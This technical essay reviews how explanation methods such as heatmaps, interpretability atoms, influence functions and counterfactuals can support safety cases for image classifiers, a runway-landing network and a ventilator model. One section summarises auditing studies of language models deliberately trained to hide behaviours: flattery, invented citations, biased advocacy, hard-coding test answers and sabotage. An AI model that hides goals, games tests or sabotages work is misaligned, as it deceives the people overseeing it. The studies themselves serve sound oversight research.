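In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. On test images, it recognized horses about as well as the best methods of the time. But for some horse pictures, the heatmap (a feature attribution shown in colors) highlighted the lower left corner instead of the horse. That corner contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that the tags were typical of that category.

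Testing couldn't reveal the fault, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images and had the same tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the fault by editing pictures. Removing the tag from horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's answer but hardly affected that of a neural network trained for comparison. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap, but nobody would have thought to make them without it.

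The comparison network also had a fault. It accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the edges of the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding to recognize aeroplanes. People had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing the fault. It became apparent only when a program grouped the heatmaps by similarity, which showed that the network recognized aeroplanes in several very different ways. Changing the padding afterwards strongly affected the network's output.

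These discoveries show that an explanation can reveal a fault that tests miss, but not how often this happens, because researchers rarely publish searches that found nothing.

### Grouping errors after the tests

Explanations can also help engineers understand errors that tests have already exposed. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, developed a method for this called HUDD with IEE, a company that makes sensors for car interiors. The program takes every test image that the network got wrong and calculates how much each unit in a layer contributed to the output. It then measures how different two images a and b are:

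distance(a, b) = √(Σ (Hₐ[i] − H_b[i])²)

where H[i] is the contribution of unit i and the sum runs over all units in the layer. Images with similar contributions go into the same group. The program repeats this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest groups. An engineer then looks at a few images from each group and tries to identify what they have in common.

One of IEE's networks sorts a driver's gaze into eight directions. HUDD sorted the network's 5,371 errors into 16 groups, so at five images per group an engineer would have to look at only 80 images. Some groups contained images of eyes looking close to the boundary between two directions, which more training images might correct. Another contained images of eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no category, so the developers had to add one. A coverage gap can reveal a missing requirement in a similar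 way.

Fahmy and colleagues also used the groups to choose new training images. For a network that locates points on a face, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 75.2%. It rose almost as much, to 73.8%, when they chose the new images without heatmaps. Across six networks, using heatmaps gave accuracy only 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points higher than the best alternative, so most of the improvement came from having more data.

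The same research group later tested whether heatmaps were necessary for grouping failures. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) made networks fail for known reasons by adding masks, sunglasses, blur, darkness and other changes to images, then compared 99 ways of grouping the failures. They measured purity, the share of a group's images that have the same planted cause. Methods that grouped images by general appearance, using an unrelated network trained on everyday pictures, had a median purity of 80%. The median was 65% for methods that used heatmaps or networks that compress images.

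Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps do badly when the cause of a failure affects the whole image. If two pictures are equally blurred, the network may respond to the mouth in one and the eyes in the other, so the heatmaps differ even though the cause is the same. The best methods for this task compared the pictures themselves, using no information about how the failing network worked, and reached a purity of more than 90%.

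HUDD also needs errors to work on. It could not have found the source tags, because the classifier got the tagged horses right.

### Faults that nobody suspects

A harder test is to plant a fault and see whether people find it without knowing what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images for one category. They counted a network as defective if adding the cue to images from other categories made it classify more than 85% of them as that category, and as sound if none of the cues did this for more than 10%.

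When the tag was in the picture, attribution maps for the defective networks usually highlighted it. But the maps often highlighted it for sound networks too, so an engineer could wrongly reject a network that ignores the tag. Guided Backpropagation marked the tag most clearly in defective networks but also tended to give the most false alarms. This fits the earlier finding that its maps hardly change when a network's weights are random. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

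Engineers who don't suspect a tag may look only at attribution maps of ordinary pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such maps don't reveal the defect. Their measurements support this less clearly, because the maps from sound and defective networks were only weakly similar for three of the four attribution methods. However, a developer usually has just one network and no sound version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unsuspected cues, but its evaluation also depends on comparing defective networks with sound ones.

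Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible misleading cues, and others did not. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Defective network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Defective network, warning |
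|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of the defective network from 4 to 3, which indicates doubt but not rejection. The only group to reject the network had both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on concepts the user has chosen. TCAV can test for a hospital tag only if somebody includes it among those concepts. An operational design domain has the same weakness, because it covers only the parameters somebody has chosen to include.

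### Planted behavior in language models

More recent experiments have used language models, which can have much subtler faults than reliance on a tag. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams who investigated the model without knowing the objective found it. This is encouraging, but it was a single model, and the same people cannot repeat such a contest once they know the answer.

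Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with a language model that acted as an automated investigator. They made 56 target models with one hidden behavior each, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favoring one country's interests, and trained them not to reveal it. The investigator prompted a target, sometimes using an additional tool, and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, so a successful run could leave an engineer with up to nine wrong guesses.

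With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another language model to write many openings for the target to continue, without examining the target's internal values. Five other tools did examine or alter those values, as in mechanistic interpretability. On the easiest group of targets, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the targets trained most strongly against confessing, they did slightly worse than conversation alone.

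Internal evidence did help in some cases. One target was biased against AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this by conversation in only one of 16 runs. The investigator succeeded in eight runs with a tool that separated the target's internal values into recognizable patterns, some of which related to regulation and criticism of government. But two tools that only generated prompts led to success in 15 of 16 runs.

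The investigator could also have the right evidence but fail to use it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Another target cheated on programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. The internal patterns included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator, or an experienced person, might have made the connection.

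These figures may not apply to a runway camera. Engineers can ask a language model questions in plain words, which makes tests without internal access unusually powerful. The planted behaviors may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the extra training that created them changes only a small part of the model. But an engineer examining a camera network would have the same difficulty working out what fault a suggestive pattern might indicate.

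### Inside a landing system

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to a network that estimates where the four corners of a runway appear in a picture taken from an approaching aircraft. A separate calculation can then find the camera's position from the corners and the runway's known dimensions. The aircraft may be several kilometers away, with the runway less than ten pixels wide. An error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of meters, mostly along the approach path.

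The network is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into small squares called patches. For each of 256 patches, it calculates an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents what it has detected there. The final step gives each patch p a score for each corner k by combining the embedding zₚ with a set of learned weights. It converts the scores into shares αₚₖ that add up to 1, and then averages the positions cₚ of the patches:

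estimated position of corner k = Σₚ αₚₖ cₚ

This step has about 1,500 weights. Valentin and colleagues kept it small so that almost everything the network learned would be in the embeddings, where they could look for it.

The model was trained on pictures from four sources: the X-Plane simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. It relies on another component to find the runway first and crop the picture around it. On the test pictures, the median error was 1.9 pixels. The mean was higher, at 4.4 pixels, because some runways were partly hidden or out of the frame.

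A separate program then searched for a set of 512 directions, called atoms, that could be added together to reproduce the embeddings:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

Here dⱼ is an atom and xⱼ is the amount of that atom in the patch. At most eight amounts can be nonzero. Ideally, each atom stands for something a person can recognize, such as the painted markings at the end of a runway. The atoms account for more than 90% of the variation in the embeddings, so the analysis may miss up to a tenth of what the network represents.

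### Sorting content from style

Valentin and colleagues argue that nobody can assure such a network unless it distinguishes content from style and relies mostly on content. Content means things that matter for finding the corners, such as runway edges. Style means incidental features such as haze or the colors of a particular simulator. To sort the atoms, they measured how often each one was active in each of the four image sources and calculated

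CV = (standard deviation of the four rates) / (mean of the four rates)

An atom that is active equally often in all four sources has a CV of 0, and one that is active in only a single source has the highest possible CV. Atoms with a CV below the median counted as content, and the rest counted as style. In a small selection of examples, the content atoms responded to threshold markings, runway edges and horizon lines, while the style atoms responded to textures and flaws in the computer graphics.

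They then estimated how much the final step relied on each atom by multiplying the atom's average amount by the size of its weights in that step. Content atoms made up 81.7% of the total for all atoms, on average over five training runs.

That percentage is hard to interpret. The dividing line is the median, so half of the atoms count as content regardless of what the network has learned. A second version of the network, which wasn't pretrained on other images, had a median error of 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9. Yet it placed 79.8% of its weight on content, which is statistically indistinguishable from the better network's figure. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't explain the difference in performance.

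The percentage also doesn't measure each atom's effect on the estimated position, which depends only on how the patches' scores compare with each other. If haze covers the whole picture evenly, its atom adds the same amount to every score, so the estimate stays the same, but the atom still counts toward the total. Removing atoms one at a time and measuring how far the estimated corners move would be a better test. Valentin and colleagues leave this for future work.

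The sorting rule also has a serious gap. It can show that a network depends on the look of one simulator, but it counts a shortcut common to all the data in the network's favor. Suppose the runways in all four sources have trees beside them and the network uses the trees to find the corners. The tree atom would be active about equally often in every source, so the rule would classify it as content. Valentin and colleagues mention the same problem with clear skies.

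Valentin and colleagues describe their condition as necessary, so a network that fails it should not be trusted, but one that passes may still be unsafe. They did not plant a fault to see whether the percentage would drop.

### A monitor for missing features

They also used the atoms to build a runtime monitor, which checks neither the input nor the output but whether the network has found the features it needs. It averages the patches' embeddings, giving more weight to those that most affected the estimated corners, and determines which atoms are present in the result. It then calculates the probability that the network can handle the picture:

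probability = σ(b + Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ)

where aⱼ is 1 if atom j is present and 0 if not, and σ is a curve that converts any number into a probability. The constant b can't be positive and the weights βⱼ can't be negative. The monitor therefore starts out doubtful, and each atom it finds can only increase its confidence. The method for fitting the weights sets most of them to zero, which in the example Valentin and colleagues report left about 34 of the 512 atoms in use. Of these, 78% were content atoms, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice.

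The monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.96, which means it has a 96% chance of scoring a randomly chosen acceptable picture higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor would get 1. The AUROC doesn't show how many acceptable pictures the monitor would reject in service, because that depends on the cutoff score engineers choose.

The test was also easy. The unacceptable pictures were crops of the same images with all four runway corners outside the frame. The result shows that the monitor can usually detect when the corners are missing, which a simple runway detector might do as well. It doesn't show that the monitor would detect a runway half covered in snow, or visible corners that the network puts in the wrong place. Valentin and colleagues did not compare it with other monitors. They also used the test pictures to find the atoms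 and took the monitor's training and evaluation pictures from the same set, so the result may be too favorable.

When the monitor rejects a picture, engineers can see which atoms were missing. If a missing atom usually responds to threshold markings, they can check whether the markings were worn or hidden. An ordinary monitor that only reports that an input is unusual gives them much less to investigate.

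### Repairs and clean results

Engineers can trace a structural coverage gap to one of a few causes, each with its own remedy. HUDD's groups of errors come closest to this. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a seat sensor that makes mistakes when a child seat holds a bag. The developer can collect more pictures of bags in child seats or, if that fails, add a radar sensor.

The remedy is less clear when an explanation raises a suspicion but no test has failed. The developers of the horse classifier could remove the tags from its training pictures, retrain it and check that adding a tag no longer changes its answers. But retraining may introduce another shortcut. For the landing network, nobody has established how much reliance on style would make a repair necessary. Deleting a style atom could also harm performance in rare conditions, as pruning can.

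A clean result is worth only as much as the method's ability to find faults. Let π be the probability, before the search, that a model has a hidden fault, and let s be the probability that the search finds such a fault. If the search never gives a false alarm, the probability that a fault remains after a clean result is

π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

Suppose the probability of a fault before the search, π, is one half. At the 58% success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, a clean result lowers that probability to 30%. On the targets that were hardest to investigate, the average success rate was 22%, and at that rate a clean result lowers it only to 44%. Repeating the search would lower it further, but by less than the formula gives if the same faults are missed in every run. To do this calculation for attribution maps of a runway network, someone would first have to measure their success rate, s.

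Planting faults is a way to measure how well explanations find them, much as mutation testing measures a test suite. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, an AI company, tried this on its own audit procedure. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the company had trained to sabotage it, and did not flag two harmless ones. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, three successes out of three give an 80% chance of success next time. If the chance of a fault was 50% before the audit, a clean result would then lower it to about 17%. But the company had not trained these saboteurs to hide their behavior, and the result applies to the whole audit, not to any explanation method within it.

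Engineers could run a similar trial on a landing system. They would train some networks on images in which trees always stand beside the runway, mix them with properly trained networks, and ask reviewers to pick out the defective ones. If reviewers with explanations did better than reviewers with only test results, the difference would measure what the explanations add.

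## What could an explanation prove in a safety case?

Even if a trial showed that explanations help reviewers find networks that rely on trees, the developers of a landing system would have to decide which claim in the safety case this result supports. There are at least four possible claims: that the network uses relevant features, such as the runway's edges; that the test data are adequate; that a pilot can recognize and reject the network's errors; and that investigators can find out why something went wrong. These claims need different evidence, and an explanation that supports one may be useless for another.

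### Interpretability as a claim

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Its top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. The developer supports this with three further claims:

| Claim | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
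| Right method | The method gives the type of explanation needed and is faithful enough to the model |
| Right context | The right people get the explanation, when and where they need it |
| Right format | Those people can understand it |

Ward and Habli treat faithfulness and user satisfaction as separate questions, so a survey of contented users can't establish that the method is right.

Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease from scans of the retina. One network turns the scan into a map of tissue types, and a second network produces a diagnosis from the map. Clinicians work in much the same order, so they can compare the map with the scan and then judge whether the diagnosis follows. Ward and Habli consider this explanation faithful by definition because it describes the system's real structure.

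Alpamayo's path could contradict its stated reasons because the part that planned the path also received the camera images. In the eye system, the second network works only from the map, so its diagnosis can't depend on anything in the scan that the map leaves out. But both networks are still opaque, and the second may respond to the map in ways no clinician would. The example also doesn't show that clinicians who see the map catch more wrong diagnoses.

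The pattern also supports only a claim of interpretability, while a safety case needs a reason why interpretability makes the system safer. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning, requires that link. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires the safety requirements to always cover performance and robustness. It treats interpretability as a "soft constraint", which developers should include only if they can link it clearly to safety outcomes. The AMLAS argument leaves a place for such additional requirements, and Ward and Habli's pattern would fit there.

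Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply AMLAS to a car that must recognize stop signs. The network must detect a sign on the car's route in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 meters of it, and report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. The engineers turn these requirements into a minimum score for finding and locating signs, then check whether the network still reaches that score in rain, fog and glare, and when signs are damaged. The evidence consists of tests on data that the developers didn't use and, where practical, formal verification; it includes no explanations.

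A network could pass its tests by recognizing junctions instead of stop signs if every junction in the test data had a stop sign. The requirement on false detections gives testers a reason to include junctions without signs, but they may not think of it. An explanation that showed the network responding to road markings could prompt them to include some.

### Taking a patient off a ventilator

The most detailed example of explanations in a safety case comes from intensive care. A mechanical ventilator breathes for a patient through a tube in the windpipe. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and if they wait too long, the patient's risk of complications such as pneumonia rises. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on hospital records to predict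 from 25 features whether a patient would be ready to have the tube removed in the next hour. The safety requirement was that the prediction be timely.

They first had to justify using a network instead of a model that people can read more easily, such as logistic regression or a decision tree. The network had the highest AUROC of the six models they compared, at 0.923, while logistic regression had 0.827 and the decision tree had 0.808. But they set no minimum score for a timely prediction, so the comparison doesn't show that the network is good enough.

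The next claim was that the training suited the safety requirement. Some patients in the records had needed the tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too early. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and one without them. Overall accuracy changed only slightly, so they picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without the failed cases was right to predict that this patient still needed the ventilator. To find out why the other was wrong, they used influence functions, which estimate how each training example z affects the error on a test case t:

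influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the network's error on an example, ∇L is the rate at which that error changes with each weight, and H is a matrix describing the curvature of the training error as the weights change together. A positive value means counting z more heavily in training would increase the error on t. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were failed cases. Among the most influential failed cases, more were harmful than helpful, so Jia and colleagues left all such patients out of the training data.

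One patient is a weak basis for that decision. The paper doesn't report how often the networks disagreed or which was right more often, which would have been better evidence and needed no explanation method. The hospital also can't exclude patients for whom removing the tube will fail, because nobody knows it has failed until afterwards, so the network will be used on them in service.

Jia and colleagues chose DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method, to show that the network used relevant features. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values for a real patient with those for a reference patient and divides the difference in output among the features. The reference patient had the lowest recorded value of every feature. On average across the dataset, the patient's level of sedation was the most important feature, followed by the oxygen supply, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures.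 Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Clinicians and a published checklist supported this ranking.

Their agreement shows that the ranking is plausible, but not that it is faithful. DeepLIFT's attributions are complete, like those of Integrated Gradients, so they may not show how the network responds to a small change. Ethnicity could also have a low average score but a large effect on a small group. Changing the recorded ethnicity of many patients and running the network again would test for such an effect directly.

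The ventilator's mode may be a more serious problem. Doctors choose the mode, and they may change it because they are already preparing to remove the tube. A network could predict the removal well by detecting these preparations, but its predictions would then do little to help doctors decide when to start them. The mode would be a shortcut, like the trees beside the runway, but clinicians reviewing the ranking would see it as a relevant feature.

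To assess robustness, Jia and colleagues generated counterfactuals for one 78-year-old woman. The network's output for her was 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means she should stay on the ventilator. The program found three altered versions of her record that brought the output below 0.5. All three had a lower airway pressure setting, a different ventilator mode and a successful trial of breathing unaided. Two changed five features and the third changed nine. Jia and colleagues concluded that the prediction is robust for this patient because at least five features must change to reverse it.

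That doesn't follow from the results. The search found five changes that were enough, but it didn't prove that four wouldn't be. The three changes common to every version might be enough on their own, and running the network once more with only those three would settle it. The number of features also doesn't show how far each has to move. A prediction that reverses when one measurement changes by a realistic sensor error is fragile, even if most counterfactuals involve more features.

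Jia and colleagues suggest that doctors could also use counterfactuals to work out what would make a patient ready. This could be dangerous if a doctor treated the counterfactuals as medical advice. Lowering the pressure setting and switching the mode would change the network's inputs, and probably its output, but might not make the patient any better at breathing.

The safety argument did not develop support for its claims that the data were adequate and the software was correct. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness claim needs evidence from many more patients, that a hospital would often need clinical trials as well, and that nobody had used the network in patient care. Of the three explanation methods, only the influence functions led them to change anything.

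### Gaps in the data and causes of accidents

Ward and Habli say that interpretation can reveal gaps and imbalances in the data, among other things. The tags in the horse pictures are an example, and a single discovery of this kind is enough to show that test data are inadequate.

Showing that the test data are adequate is much harder. The developer would need a complete list of what the network relies on, and would have to check that the data vary each item independently of the others. The atoms extracted from the landing network come closest to such a list, but they are incomplete.

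Paterson and colleagues explain that, under the AMLAS guidance, verification data don't have to be balanced and should contain a larger share of difficult but realistic cases than usual. An explanation can suggest cases to add. Once the testers have added them, the test result is the evidence in the safety case, and a reviewer can judge it without trusting the explanation.

Explanations are easier to support after an accident than before one. Ward notes in *Interpretability requirements* that projects need interpretability for different reasons. One may have to explain accidents afterwards, perhaps in court, while another can't allow any accident and so needs to predict the model's behavior in advance. Explaining an accident is easier because the investigator has only one input to explain and can rerun the network on it. If the landing network misplaced a runway and the error disappears when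 the investigator edits out the trees, the trees clearly mattered in that picture.

They may not be the only cause. Removing a shadow might also correct the error, just as three different sets of changes reversed the prediction for the ventilator patient. Ward and Habli cite research showing that several explanations of quite different kinds can closely match the same model, and there is currently no method for choosing between them. A manufacturer might therefore prefer the explanation that attributes the error to the weather.

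A successful investigation also comes too late to support the claim that the first flight will be safe. It can support the claim that the operator will find and correct the causes of incidents in service. That claim depends at least as much on keeping the exact inputs and weights as on any explanation method.

### When a person has to catch the error

If the safety case relies on pilots to reject bad advice, the explanation on their display is one of the aircraft's functions. It needs requirements and tests like any other, and safety engineers have to consider how it could fail. Suppose the cockpit assistant recommends airport B because of fuel, but the display gives weather as the reason. The pilots check the weather, find that it matches the display, and accept a recommendation based on a faulty fuel calculation. Tests of the display can show that pilots receive the correct reasons in a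 readable form, but they provide no evidence about how often the network is wrong.

The pilots' contribution can be quantified. If the assistant is wrong in a fraction e of its recommendations and pilots reject a fraction c of the wrong ones, they accept a wrong recommendation in a fraction e(1 − c) of cases. For example, if one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and pilots reject 90% of the wrong ones, they accept a wrong recommendation in one case in 10,000. But the 90% has to be measured in trials where real users receive wrong advice.

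Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with 457 hospital clinicians, published in 2023 as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73.0% without help. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. Advice from deliberately biased models, such as one biased toward diagnosing pneumonia in very old patients, lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heatmaps. That difference of about two points was not statistically significant, so the trial is little evidence that heatmaps protect clinicians from a bad model.

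*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The model was about as accurate as the participants, who judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. The participants were members of the public, and professionals with their own knowledge of the task might be harder to persuade.

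In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues had 32 professional pilots use a decision-support system to choose where to divert a flight. Some versions of the system recommended an airport, while others continuously provided information to help pilots reach their own decision. Continuous support helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and it sped up their decisions when combined with recommendations. The study did not measure how often explanations lead pilots to reject wrong advice, but it suggests that showing pilots runway lengths and fuel figures early may be more useful than justifying a choice afterwards, since they can check a runway length against the chart.

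None of these experiments would justify a figure like 90%. A developer claiming such a figure would have to run trials with qualified pilots, a realistic workload and enough wrong recommendations to measure c. The trials should also count how often pilots reject good advice, because an explanation that makes them suspicious of every recommendation would raise c and still make the system useless.

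### Explanations compared with structural coverage

Structural coverage is practical for certifiers because it has a fixed criterion, a repeatable measurement, a stopping point for testing, and a defined action when there is a gap. We can assess the ventilator evidence on the same four points.

Jia and colleagues had sensible technical reasons for choosing DeepLIFT, including that plain gradients can be zero for features that matter, but nothing required them to use it. Another team could have chosen SHAP for equally sensible reasons and got a different ranking. Jia and colleagues note that there are still no agreed measures for comparing explanation methods. The plain gradient and GradCAM both passed one set of sanity checks, but in another evaluation GradCAM was among the best methods and the gradient did not stand out. Without a fixed criterion, a developer could try several methods and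 submit the most reassuring result.

Repeatability is the easiest property to achieve, but a repeatable explanation can still be misleading. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions each time for the same network, patient and reference, though they may change if another engineer picks a different reference patient. Methods that draw random samples, such as LIME, can give different results between runs, but engineers can record the random seed and reuse it to reproduce a result.

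It is also unclear when a developer has explained enough predictions. Jia and colleagues explained one prediction with influence functions and another with counterfactuals. Explaining every prediction in the dataset would be a finite task, but it would cover only the network's behavior on those patients and would not reveal an unintended function that none of them triggered. MC/DC, by contrast, covers every condition in the source code.

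The action that an explanation should prompt is the least clear of all. Nobody had decided in advance what to do if ethnicity ranked fifth instead of near the bottom. That result might have been a reason to reject the network, collect more data or ask the clinicians whether ethnicity might be medically relevant. A coverage gap, by contrast, has a short list of possible remedies.

A developer could fix much of this by setting a limit before looking at any results. For the landing network, the limit might be that removing the trees from a picture moves no estimated corner by more than two pixels. If 1,000 suitable pictures produced no violations, the 3/N formula would support a violation rate of at most 0.3%. This requirement has a criterion, a measurement, a stopping point and an obvious response to failure. It is an ordinary robustness test, although an explanation may have given the developer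 the idea for it.

### Qualifying an explanation tool

An attribution map may lead an engineer to suspect that a network relies on the trees in its input pictures. If the engineer edits the trees out of some pictures and runs the network again, the results are valid even if the map was wrong, so the tool that drew the map needs no qualification. The tool does need qualification if the developer relies on its output without such a check, particularly if the output shows no problem.

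DO-330, the companion document to DO-178C on tools, defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A verification tool that could at worst fail to detect an error needs TQL-5. At assurance levels A and B, it needs TQL-4 if the developer also uses its results to justify reducing some other verification or development work. An explanation tool would need TQL-4 at those levels if its clean results replaced the search for unintended functions.

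To qualify a tool, the developer writes down what it should do and tests whether it does. An engineer can check a coverage tool by working out by hand which conditions the test TTF exercises in the spoiler routine and comparing the answer with the tool's report. But there is no independently known right answer to compare with an attribution map of a runway network.

An engineer may still be able to confirm that a tool calculates its formula correctly by working out Shapley values by hand for a function with two inputs and checking that the tool agrees. But a tool that passes this test can give "A and B" and "A or B" the same explanation. Qualifying the tool this way would show that its calculation is right, but not that the calculation can reveal an unintended function. In the ventilator argument, the second point falls under a claim that the choice of method is reasonable, which the authors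 support with their own reasoning.

Networks with planted faults provide a partial ground truth. If a tool exposed the fault in each of 30 such networks, the 3/N formula would support a claim that it misses no more than 10% of faults of that type. The developer would need to train all 30, preferably with the same architecture and data as the real network, plus some sound networks to measure false alarms. The result still might not apply to a natural fault that nobody thought to plant.

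Logic-based explanations are easier to qualify because each is a definite claim that certain inputs guarantee a certain output, so a single counterexample is enough to expose an error in the tool. Readable models largely avoid the problem of qualifying explanations. But neither option suits the large image networks that developers most want to explain.

### Road vehicles

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. The standard lists many topics that the argument must address but mostly lets developers choose the methods and set the thresholds. A developer could therefore include an explanation as part of the evidence, as long as they can defend its use to the assessor.

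ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, also calls for an assurance argument that connects safety requirements to evidence about the data, the model and its verification. Paterson and colleagues list it among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported. They describe how Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The resulting safety case depended heavily on a precise description of the operating conditions and on evaluation in a simulator. Neither UL 4600 nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a measure of faithfulness that an explanation has to meet.

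SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded research project led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, had a more ambitious aim of making deep learning certifiable in cars, trains and spacecraft by making it explainable and traceable. Its designs also add supervision and fallback functions around the network, much as EASA's risk mitigation does, so a successful demonstration wouldn't show how much the explanations contributed.

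### Necessary, helpful or a distraction?

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, make a strong case for explanation as a core part of certification. They argue that good test results are valid only within limits nobody knows precisely, because a network may fail when the data change or a rare event occurs. They want to replace "trust by performance" with "trust by understanding". Under their proposal, which they compare to structural inspection, certifiers would check explanations against known physics, look for explanations that become unstable under stress, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain.

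An inspector who finds a crack in a wing can measure it, and engineers know from theory and experiment how a crack of that length affects the wing's strength. Nobody has established a similar relationship between an attribution map and a network's failure rate. Checking explanations against physics may work in fluid mechanics, the source of many of Vinuesa and colleagues' examples, because an explanation that contradicts the conservation of energy must reflect a fault in either the model or the explanation method. But no law of physics determines which pixels a network should use to recognize a runway sign. Vinuesa and colleagues themselves warn that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation.

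At the other extreme, some researchers think explanations draw effort away from testing. Jia and colleagues discuss a 2021 article by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who call current explanation methods a "false hope" for health care and recommend thorough validation of the model's performance instead. An explanation describes what a model does but does not establish that the model should do it. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown they work. In aviation, the committee writing ED-324 similarly equates safety with performance at agreed thresholds.

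This position is persuasive where testing can demonstrate the required failure rate, as it might at assurance level C. It is much less persuasive at level A, where no practical amount of testing is enough. It also depends on good test data, which the horse classifier did not have.

Some take a middle position and accept explanations only as supporting evidence. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but can't assure safety on their own. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include mechanistic evidence as one of seven families, alongside others such as test results, formal methods and field data. But they also say that nobody can interpret the internal mechanisms of large networks causally, so arguments that depend on understanding each component don't fully apply.

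The middle position fits the evidence best, though it can be an excuse for vagueness. A safety case that lists attribution maps as "supporting evidence" without naming the claim they support gives the certifier nothing to check. The developer should be able to say what would have been different if the explanation had come out badly. For the influence functions, the training data would have been different. Jia and colleagues never had to work out what would have changed for the DeepLIFT ranking, because it did not come out badly.
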